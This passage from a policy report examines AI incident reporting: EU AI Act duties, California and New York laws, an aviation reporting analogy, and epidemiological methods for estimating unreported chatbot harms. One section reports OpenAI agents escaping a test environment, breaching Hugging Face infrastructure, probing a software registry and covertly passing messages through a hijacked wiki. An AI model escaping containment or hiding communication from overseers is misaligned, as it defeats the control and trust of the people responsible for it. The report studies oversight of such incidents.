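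There is no good evidence that the databases change models. McGregor's "corporations" could include model developers, but the post names none and gives no example of a fix. Richards and colleagues found no response that a developer or deployer appeared to have submitted itself, although the editors had invited them to respond. But the study looked only at public responses, so it would miss an engineer who read an entry and wrote a test for the same fault without mentioning it publicly.

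A database's influence would also be hard to separate from that of the news it draws on. OpenAI did not need a database to learn about Kumma the teddy bear, because reporters were already asking about it. A database is more likely to matter for a pattern that no single article reveals, such as several small cases involving the same model. Developers could show that a database prompted a change by citing the incident's number when they announce it, as software companies do with CVE numbers.

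## Legal duties to report AI incidents

Laws can make companies report incidents they would rather keep quiet, but there are still few such laws for AI. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules require companies to tell the government about illegal content and to give users a way to report problems. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

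Most of these laws require the company behind the AI to report incidents to a government office. They rarely give a role to the school, clinic or police force that first saw the harm.

Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, so OpenAI is the provider of GPT-4o and FoloToy would be the provider of its talking bear. A "deployer" is an organisation, such as a school or hospital, that uses an AI system in its work.

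| Law | Who must act | Trigger | To whom and how fast | Part for a school, clinic or police force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | National regulator, within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread cases) | None | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules don't yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | The provider first, then the regulator, immediately | Must report on systems it uses | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
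| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | EU AI Office, "without undue delay" | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | State emergency office, within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | May report as a member of the public | In force |
| California SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | None, since the report is a yearly total | State suicide prevention office, yearly | None | In force, with reports from July 2027 |
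| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Severe safety incident | State government, within 72 hours | None | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US Take It Down Act | Platform hosting users' posts | Valid request about an intimate image | Removal within 48 hours, with no report | May send the request if authorised | In force |

### The EU's reporting duties

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The word "indirectly" is important for chatbots, which mostly harm people by influencing what they believe or do.

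Under Article 73, a company that provides a high-risk system must tell the national regulator about any serious incident. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of such systems, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Providers that fail to report a serious incident face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins.

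Article 26 requires downstream institutions themselves to report incidents to the AI system's provider. If a school found that its exam-scoring software had unfairly failed disabled pupils, it would have to tell the provider immediately. Police have the same duty but may hold back sensitive operational data. No other law in the table makes a school, hospital or police force contact the company that can fix the system. Article 26 covers only systems that the institution itself uses, so a school would not have to report an incident involving a chatbot on a pupil's phone.

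Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible fixes (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The Act doesn't define "undue delay". Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. It sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code also lists police reports, news stories and incident databases as places for developers to look for incidents. A hospital's letter could therefore start the reporting process, though the hospital has no duty to write one.

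### What the EU postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. For AI used in education, employment and law enforcement, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices start later.

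Article 26 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the only duty that would require schools and hospitals to notify providers is at least a year away. The amended timetable in *Article 113* keeps a general start date of 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reports. But the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little or nothing to apply to yet.

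The guidance on Article 73 also appears unfinished. The European Commission consulted on a draft from September to November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The draft came with a reporting form, and Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. There was no sign of one by early December. The draft covers only high-risk systems, and developers reporting under Article 55 use a separate template from November 2025.

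Since 2 December 2026, another part of the omnibus has banned AI systems that make CSAM or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers nudify apps. It also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable, repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

This should give a school's complaint more weight, though it is not a reporting duty. Under the preamble, providers should correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. If a school in Germany told a developer exactly how a pupil had made a fake nude, the developer could no longer say it didn't know its filter had failed. The school would still have to find out which generator the pupil used. Developers of open-weight models need only make corrections that are reasonable given how they released the model.

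The preamble also says the ban should not prevent testing for CSAM where national law permits it, which could help engineers check a fix. Enforcement may be slow, because when national regulators ask the AI Office to act on a system that it alone supervises, the Office has up to four months to tell them whether it will.

### OpenAI's reports to the AI Office

The best-known tests of Article 55 so far involve runaway AI agents rather than injured users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, and argues that it was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the incident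 fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The Commission confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had not formally reported another incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

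News reports conflict on whether OpenAI filed an incident report about a third incident. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. TNW reported that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but Euractiv says it had not. Both cite the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have linked the warning to the wrong incident. Euractiv's account is somewhat more convincing because it is later and goes through the three incidents one by one.

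Nobody has shown that the wiki case caused harm, so it has no date of first harm. Outside researchers found the posts, but OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting such events faster, the first change publicly linked to the case.

TNW identifies two gaps in the rules. The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, so an incident without measurable harm has no obvious deadline. Article 55 applies only once a developer has put a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research model. The EU also doesn't require an independent investigation, as GovAI points out, so the developer's account may be the only one the AI Office receives.

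Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for providing incomplete information. In October, Euronews described the lab incidents as the rules' first enforcement test (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and what they had changed in response. If the Commission had to ask, the reports it had received evidently did not give it a reliable total. It has not published a count that would let outsiders compare companies.

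### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly about catastrophes. A developer must report a critical safety incident, which can take four forms:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

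The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face breach, which helps explain why it fell below the threshold. Members of the public, including doctors, can report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office asks for the same four kinds of incident, and few doctors will ever see one. The first yearly summary of reports is due from January 2027, so California has not yet had to publish a count.

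New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 243, another California law, addresses harms closer to those clinicians see. It covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information.

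A yearly total of crisis-line referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users were in danger or because the operator's software got better at recognising them. It would also miss the conversations in which a chatbot should have suggested a crisis line and didn't, the ones a developer most needs to examine.

### Duties to remove images and report threats

Under the Take It Down Act, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of receiving a request from the person shown or someone acting for them. The request must include the image's location and a statement that the person shown didn't consent to its publication. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms have had to offer this process since May 2026.

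The removal process doesn't require the platform to find out which model made the image or to tell its developer. After Snapchat removes a boy's AI-generated picture, he could make another with the same image-generation app. The victim would then have to send a new request, because the second picture isn't a copy of the first. Platforms could add an optional question to the removal form about which app made the image, but many victims would not know the answer.

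Rules on threats give companies more discretion. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (March 2026), OpenAI broke no Canadian law when it banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker without calling the police, and it would have broken no American one. Canada's privacy law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency, and the US Stored Communications Act lets it disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Neither law requires disclosure, so a Canadian duty to report threats would need new legislation.

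Van Dort suggests copying the American duty to report child sexual abuse material, which carries fines of up to $850,000 for a large company's first failure to report. Companies would send serious threats to a tip line, and independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. She also points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires online platforms to alert the authorities if they suspect a serious threat to someone's life or safety.

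Expert screening would partly answer the privacy objection, because police would visit fewer innocent people. It would also take borderline decisions away from companies that may worry about publicity. However, Van Dort wants companies to report what their algorithms flag, including the false alarms that OpenAI's reviewers now discard, so the tip line would need a very large staff. She accepts that a duty to report might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

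### One patient and seven laws

Suppose a woman talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night for five months. She comes to believe it is sending her coded warnings, stops eating and spends two weeks in hospital. Her doctors read the conversations and conclude the chatbot made her illness worse.

If a woman in France is treated in hospital for harm linked to a general-purpose chatbot she used at home, Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't help. It requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and a chatbot used this way is not normally one. Article 26, which sets duties for those who use high-risk systems, doesn't apply to the hospital because it never used the chatbot, or to the woman because the Act excludes personal use.

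Article 55 might apply, since two weeks in hospital could well count as serious harm to health, and "indirectly" is broad enough to cover a delusion that a chatbot encouraged. But the developer must first learn that she fell ill. No law requires the hospital to connect the diagnosis in its files to the conversations on the developer's servers. Even if her doctors write to the developer, it can reply that she was already becoming ill, which is often impossible to disprove.

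If the developer accepts that its model probably contributed, it has 15 days under the Code to report to the AI Office. The hospital has no right to see that report or learn what the developer changed. If the chatbot runs on a small company's model without "systemic risk", the company has no duty under Article 55.

In California, SB 53 does not cover the patient's delusion, since it is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control over the model. SB 243 applies only if the chatbot counts as a companion, which is debatable for a general-purpose product. Even if it does, her case would count toward that law's yearly total only if the chatbot had referred her to a crisis service. New York's law is not yet in force and would probably exclude her case for the same reason as SB 53. The Take It Down Act does not apply because there is no image, and a duty to report threats would not apply because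 she threatened nobody.

If she died, the Code's reporting deadline in Europe would shorten to 10 days. SB 53 would still not require a report, although her family could sue.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. In response, the United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976.

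A pilot who strays into restricted airspace, for example, can describe the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which, unlike NASA, can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot with questions. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name and remove identifying details from the rest. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.

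The pilot can use the returned slip to prove they reported the violation. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still put it on record, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within 10 days and the FAA had found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

A system like ASRS could also work for reviewers and engineers inside AI companies, who may see a problem long before anyone else. It could also help a nurse who worries about admitting that a patient on her ward followed a chatbot's advice. Two features of ASRS would need to change. Removing every identifying detail would prevent the developer from finding the conversation, so whoever receives the report would have to keep the conversation's ID and pass it on with the patient's consent. Immunity from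 a regulator's fine would also matter less to an AI company than to a pilot, since the company may fear lawsuits and bad publicity more.

### Mandatory, voluntary and mixed systems

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that, without it, companies choose what the public learns. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies deciding what to report, when and how after recent AI breakouts. The RubyGems case supports this argument, since outside researchers disclosed it about four months after it happened. It also shows the limits of a legal duty, because Article 55 was already in force and the Commission still had no formal report.

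The most practical objection to a reporting duty is the burden it creates. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that a broad or vague duty can discourage people from taking part or give a regulator more poor reports than it can handle. Amazon's million or so retracted CyberTipline reports are an example of the second problem. Regulators also have little money for sorting reports. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone was investing $4 billion in Anthropic.

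Voluntary systems can collect reports of near misses and small faults that no sensible law would cover. The FAA runs at least eight such systems for different groups of aviation workers. They depend on trust, because a company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Wei and Heim therefore advise against using one system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. Systems with both aims were rare in the industries they studied.

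Collecting reports from more than one kind of reporter can also make the record more complete. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had filed. The gain could be much larger for chatbot harms, because the doctor and the developer each know only part of what happened.

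A company may also worry that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That would not necessarily stop a bereaved family from using the facts in court. Lawmakers could give AI companies the protection that American hospitals have for their confidential safety reports, but this would disadvantage families who sue, such as the Raines. A reasonable compromise would protect the report while leaving the underlying chat logs and emails available to the courts.

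An agency can more easily justify keeping secret how an agent broke out of a test environment than how many hospital admissions were linked to a chatbot. If it keeps both confidential, other developers cannot check their own models for the same fault.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend a mixed system in which reporting is at first mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for everything else. This is the most convincing of the three options, but much depends on who defines "severe". California's definition would exclude the case of the woman in the French hospital. A definition that included deaths and hospital admissions would cover her case without requiring a report on every bad answer, provided the hospital had somewhere to send it and the developer had to reply.

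## Estimating missed cases and finding patterns in reports

Even if a law required hospitals to report chatbot harms, the reports alone would not show how many cases went unreported. Public health agencies have the same problem with infections and drug side effects, and have developed ways to estimate the number of missed cases. Several of these methods could work for AI harms, but they need data that few schools, clinics or developers now share.

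### The arithmetic of loss

The number of useful reports a developer can expect equals the number of people harmed times the probability that a case gets through every step between the harm and the right team. In this invented example, a chatbot harms 1,000 people.

| Step | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| An institution notices the harm | 30% | 300 |
| Someone links it to AI | 40% | 120 |
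| Someone traces it to a model | 50% | 60 |
| Someone reports it to the developer | 10% | 6 |
| The report reaches the right team | 50% | 3 |

Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the step before. Multiplied together, they give 0.3%, so each useful report represents about 333 people harmed. Epidemiologists run the same calculation in reverse. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* estimates the true number of infections from the reported number by dividing the count at each step by the probability of passing that step.

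*Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* distinguishes under-ascertainment from under-reporting. Under-ascertainment occurs when sick people never contact a health service. Under-reporting occurs when they do, but staff misdiagnose the illness or fail to report it. In the example, most of the 700 people lost at the start would probably count as under-ascertainment, and a better reporting form would not capture them.

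Adding ten percentage points helps most at the step with the lowest share. At the reporting step it would double the total, from 3 reports to 6. At the noticing step it would raise the total to 4, and at any other step to fewer than 4. But ten points are harder to gain at some steps than at others. Counsellors can be trained fairly cheaply to ask about chatbots, whereas the Lancaster families have tried for three years to learn which app made the images, without success. It is therefore more useful to compare the proportional gain for the same money. If a budget could raise either reporting from 10% to 15% or the link to AI from 40% to 80%, the second option would be better, because it would double the total instead of increasing it by half.

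The steps also affect one another. If reporting doubled but the extra volume halved the share of reports that reached the right team, the developer would still get 3 useful reports. Open-source maintainers had a similar problem with reports of software flaws found by AI.

Nobody has measured these percentages for AI, and errors in them multiply. If each of the five could be a third lower or a third higher, 3 useful reports could mean that anywhere from about 240 to about 7,600 people were harmed. *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, an Australian study that used this method, warns that a single figure can give a misleading impression of certainty. OpenAI's estimate of users in distress can't serve as the starting number, because it covers distress from any cause.

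Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If each affected person had a 0.3% probability of generating a useful report, a harm that affected 200 people would have a 55% chance of generating none.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of users or conversations, and public databases don't have one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. This could mean that OpenAI's products are riskier, that more people use them or that journalists write about them more.

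Self-driving cars are a rare case in which researchers can check news-based counts against mandatory company reports. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to publish the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

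Some of that gap is unsurprising, since few newspapers cover minor collisions. But the two series were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a statistically significant match. A rise in the database's count was therefore a poor guide to whether collisions had risen.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by the miles driven. The monthly count was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, possibly by chance. The equivalent measure for chatbots would be conversations or hours of use, which only developers know. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a weak substitute for the number of people making fake images.

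Publicity can change the number of reports even when the product stays the same. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Before any media coverage, the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month about it. That rose to about 26 when newspapers covered patients' complaints and to 79 during a series of television stories (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020, *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*). Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories had mentioned, rose from less than one a month to 24.

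MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect are more likely to feel it or to blame the drug for an ordinary symptom. Some patients may just have learned where to report side effects. The wave of articles about "AI psychosis" in 2025 could have affected reports about chatbots in both ways.

Duplicate reports also inflate the total. In the World Health Organization's drug database, 2.5% of reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates, but the rate was 11% among those taken from published literature, according to *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*. In the American database, between 66% and 87% of literature-based reports in early 2021 were duplicates. AI incident databases rely almost entirely on published accounts, so the higher rates for literature-based reports are the more relevant comparison.

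Other practices make the count too low. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, records a malware campaign once, however many victims it had. The insurance proposal *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that missing reports far outnumber the extra ones that publicity brings, but it measures neither.

### How much drug monitoring misses

In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug side effects in hospitals or general practice, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

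Even serious harms often go unreported. In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of the 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national programme.

The 94% underreporting figure for drugs can't be applied to AI, because it depends on an independent search for cases and nobody has done a comparable search for AI harms. AI reporting is probably worse. A drug is named on a prescription, and doctors have had decades to get used to reporting side effects, whereas a patient may never mention a chatbot and the clinic has no established place to report it. In the invented example, 6 of the 1,000 harmed people lead to a report, compared with about 60 at the drug median.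 Some AI faults, though, are so visible that thousands of users complain within hours, as they did about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

A few clinics could measure how often cases go unreported. For six months, staff would ask every new psychiatric patient the same questions about chatbots. Researchers would then count how many of the cases they identified had been reported to a developer or regulator. The Danish and Vanderbilt searches of existing notes could not measure this.

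### Comparing one chatbot's reports with the rest

Drug regulators can find useful patterns without knowing how many people take a drug. They check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. The example here applies it to invented reports about chatbots.

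| | Delusions | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | a = 20 | b = 80 |
| All other chatbots | c = 50 | d = 950 |

The ratio is (a/b) / (c/d), or (20/80) / (50/950), which is 4.75. To find the 95% confidence interval, an analyst takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and converts both results back. The square root here is 0.289, so the interval runs from about 2.7 to 8.4. Regulators usually look more closely if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so this chatbot would qualify.

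Delusions make up a larger share of this chatbot's reports than of the others', and the difference is larger than chance would easily explain. This does not show that the chatbot causes delusions or that its users face a higher risk. If it has as many users as all the other chatbots combined, it has fewer delusion reports per user, since it has 20 such reports and the others have 50. Its ratio would then be high only because its users report little else. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to rank products.

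Duplicate reports can create a signal. If the 20 reports described only five patients, each counted four times, the corrected ratio would be 1.2, with an interval from about 0.5 to 3.1, and the signal would disappear. Publicity about a competitor can also hide a signal. If news coverage produced 200 extra delusion reports about another chatbot, the ratio would fall to 0.95 without any change in the first chatbot.

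Someone therefore has to read the reports behind a high ratio to check for duplicates, other causes and a plausible order of events. Outsiders often find this difficult even with drug reports, because regulators withhold the written case descriptions to protect patients' privacy. Chatbot transcripts would probably stay private for the same reason.

An analyst who checks many combinations will also find false signals. With 20 chatbots and 10 types of harm, there are 200 ratios to calculate, and about five would pass the confidence test by luck even if every chatbot had the same pattern of reports.

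### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and then counting the tagged fish in a second catch. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how two lists of patients can take the place of the two catches.

Suppose schools in a region list 60 pupils harmed by chatbots, clinics list 40, and 8 pupils appear on both lists. The schools listed 8 of the clinics' 40 cases, or 20%. If the clinics' cases are typical, the schools also listed 20% of all cases, so the total is 60 / 0.2 = 300. The general formula is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. The two lists contain 92 different pupils, so an estimated 208 are on neither list.

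The estimate changes a lot with the number of matches. With 4 matches instead of 8, the total would be 600, and with 12 it would be 200. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version of the formula that works better for small samples, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 277 here.

Both formulas assume that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If school counsellors refer pupils to the clinics, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. If schools stop pursuing cases once a clinic takes over, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work showing that researchers can't test this assumption directly. A third list can help them estimate how the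 other two depend on each other, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three.

The public AI databases are a poor choice for this method because they index similar public reports, as Paeth and colleagues note, and most of those reports are news stories. Suppose there are 300 real cases and the press covers 100 of them. One database includes 60 of those 100 and another includes 40, each at random. On average they will share 24 cases, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. This estimate counts only the cases in the news and misses the 200 that the press didn't cover.

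Pairing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker would be even worse. The tracker only re-sorts that database's cases, so the formula would return the database's size.

### Letting the public report, and adding up the results

Reports would be more useful if they came from the people affected. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can describe a bad experience. For ChatGPT, these people could include users' friends and relatives, and for a medical scribe they would include patients as well as staff. A report could contain a transcript, or just a relative's account of what the chatbot had been telling someone for two weeks.

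An administrator would combine the reports continuously and act when a pattern passed an agreed threshold. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer could withdraw a faulty version immediately but could also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outsider would be freer to publish the findings but would have less information, no power to change the model and often no secure funding.

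Dai, Raji and colleagues use two American systems to show why adding up reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply, but does not analyse the complaints for patterns. The vaccine reporting system VAERS looks for side effects that are reported unusually often, and has found several that way. A complaint about a chatbot arguably needs both a reply and analysis alongside other complaints.

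The main weaknesses are that people may not know about the system, may not bother to use it or may try to manipulate it with false reports. The researchers knew of no system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so nobody can say how serious these problems would be.

### A test that updates with every report

A conventional statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps to that rate only if it is run once. Administrators who watch reports arrive will want to check them constantly, and if they rerun the test after every report, they will eventually get a false alarm.

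*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests that avoid this. The tests look for groups that send more than their share of reports. One version works like a series of bets. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users, and the administrator wants to know whether they send more than 20% of reports, twice their share of users. An imaginary gambler starts with £1. The money grows by 40% after each report from a teenager and shrinks by 10% after each report from anyone else.

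If teenagers send exactly 20% of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If they send fewer, the gambler tends to lose. In either case, a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching £10 to one in ten. The administrator can therefore check after every report and raise an alarm if the gambler reaches £10, with at most a 10% risk of a false alarm.

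If teenagers send half the reports, the gambler will typically reach £10 after about 20 reports. Testing 29 groups requires a higher target of £290 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 10%, but reaching it takes only about 50 reports. The published method also adjusts the bet sizes as reports arrive.

The researchers tried the tests on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used 29 groups based on age and sex. The betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Studies did not confirm the risk to young men until later. The researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, but a new harm from a chatbot might not have a name yet.

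They also used real data from 2019 to simulate complaints from people refused a mortgage by three large American lenders. Finding patterns was harder here because there were 115 groups and the differences between them were smaller. When people in better financial health were more likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to find a group over-represented by more than 20%. People in the first group it found were refused despite healthy finances at about 1.7 times the average rate. With the threshold at 80% instead of 20%, the test needed more than 16,000 reports.

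A group can also stand out because its members complain more. If teenagers are twice as likely as other users to report the same harm, they will send twice as many reports per person even if they are harmed no more often. The simulation included an extreme case in which people with the worst finances complained most. In one setting, a faster but less strict test picked groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above normal.

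The tests also require each group's share of all users. For vaccines, the researchers could estimate this from government figures. For a chatbot, only the developer is likely to know how many users are teenagers, so an outside administrator would need its help. If the administrator also knew what share of users had each model version, it could test whether one version was attracting more than its share of complaints.

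### What institutions would have to share

To use the reporting odds ratio and the betting test, analysts would need only a few details from a school, clinic or police force: the product, the version if known, the type of harm, the month and the person's age band. Institutions would have to use the same categories and report every type of harm they see, because if a database contained only reports of delusions, there would be nothing to compare them with. They would also need to send reports promptly. If police waited until after a trial, their cases could arrive a year late and all at once.

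Even these few details can identify someone. A small town may have only one 15-year-old who went to hospital after using a particular chatbot. The Danish researchers had to avoid publishing very small numbers, and a shared database could do the same by combining small towns or reporting by quarter instead of by month. That would protect the teenager's privacy but make a new problem harder to spot.

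Overlap estimates pose a much greater privacy risk, because someone has to recognise the same person on different lists. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* matched dengue patients across three French data sources by date of birth, sex, postal code and the date of the blood sample. If a school and a clinic exchanged such details about chatbot harms, teachers could learn about a pupil's psychiatric treatment, or her doctor could learn about a police investigation.

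An independent body could match the records and return only totals. Schools and clinics could replace each person's details with a code before sending them, but a computer could quickly break an ordinary code by trying every combination of birth date, sex and postcode. The code would have to depend on a secret key that the matching body never sees. Spelling mistakes and changes of address would still hide some matches. If the body missed two of the eight shared pupils, the estimate would rise from 300 to 400.

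The developer's data would be the least intrusive, because monthly totals of users and conversations, divided by model version and broad age group, would identify nobody. Developers may consider these totals commercially sensitive, but a regulator could receive them in confidence and publish only the resulting rates.
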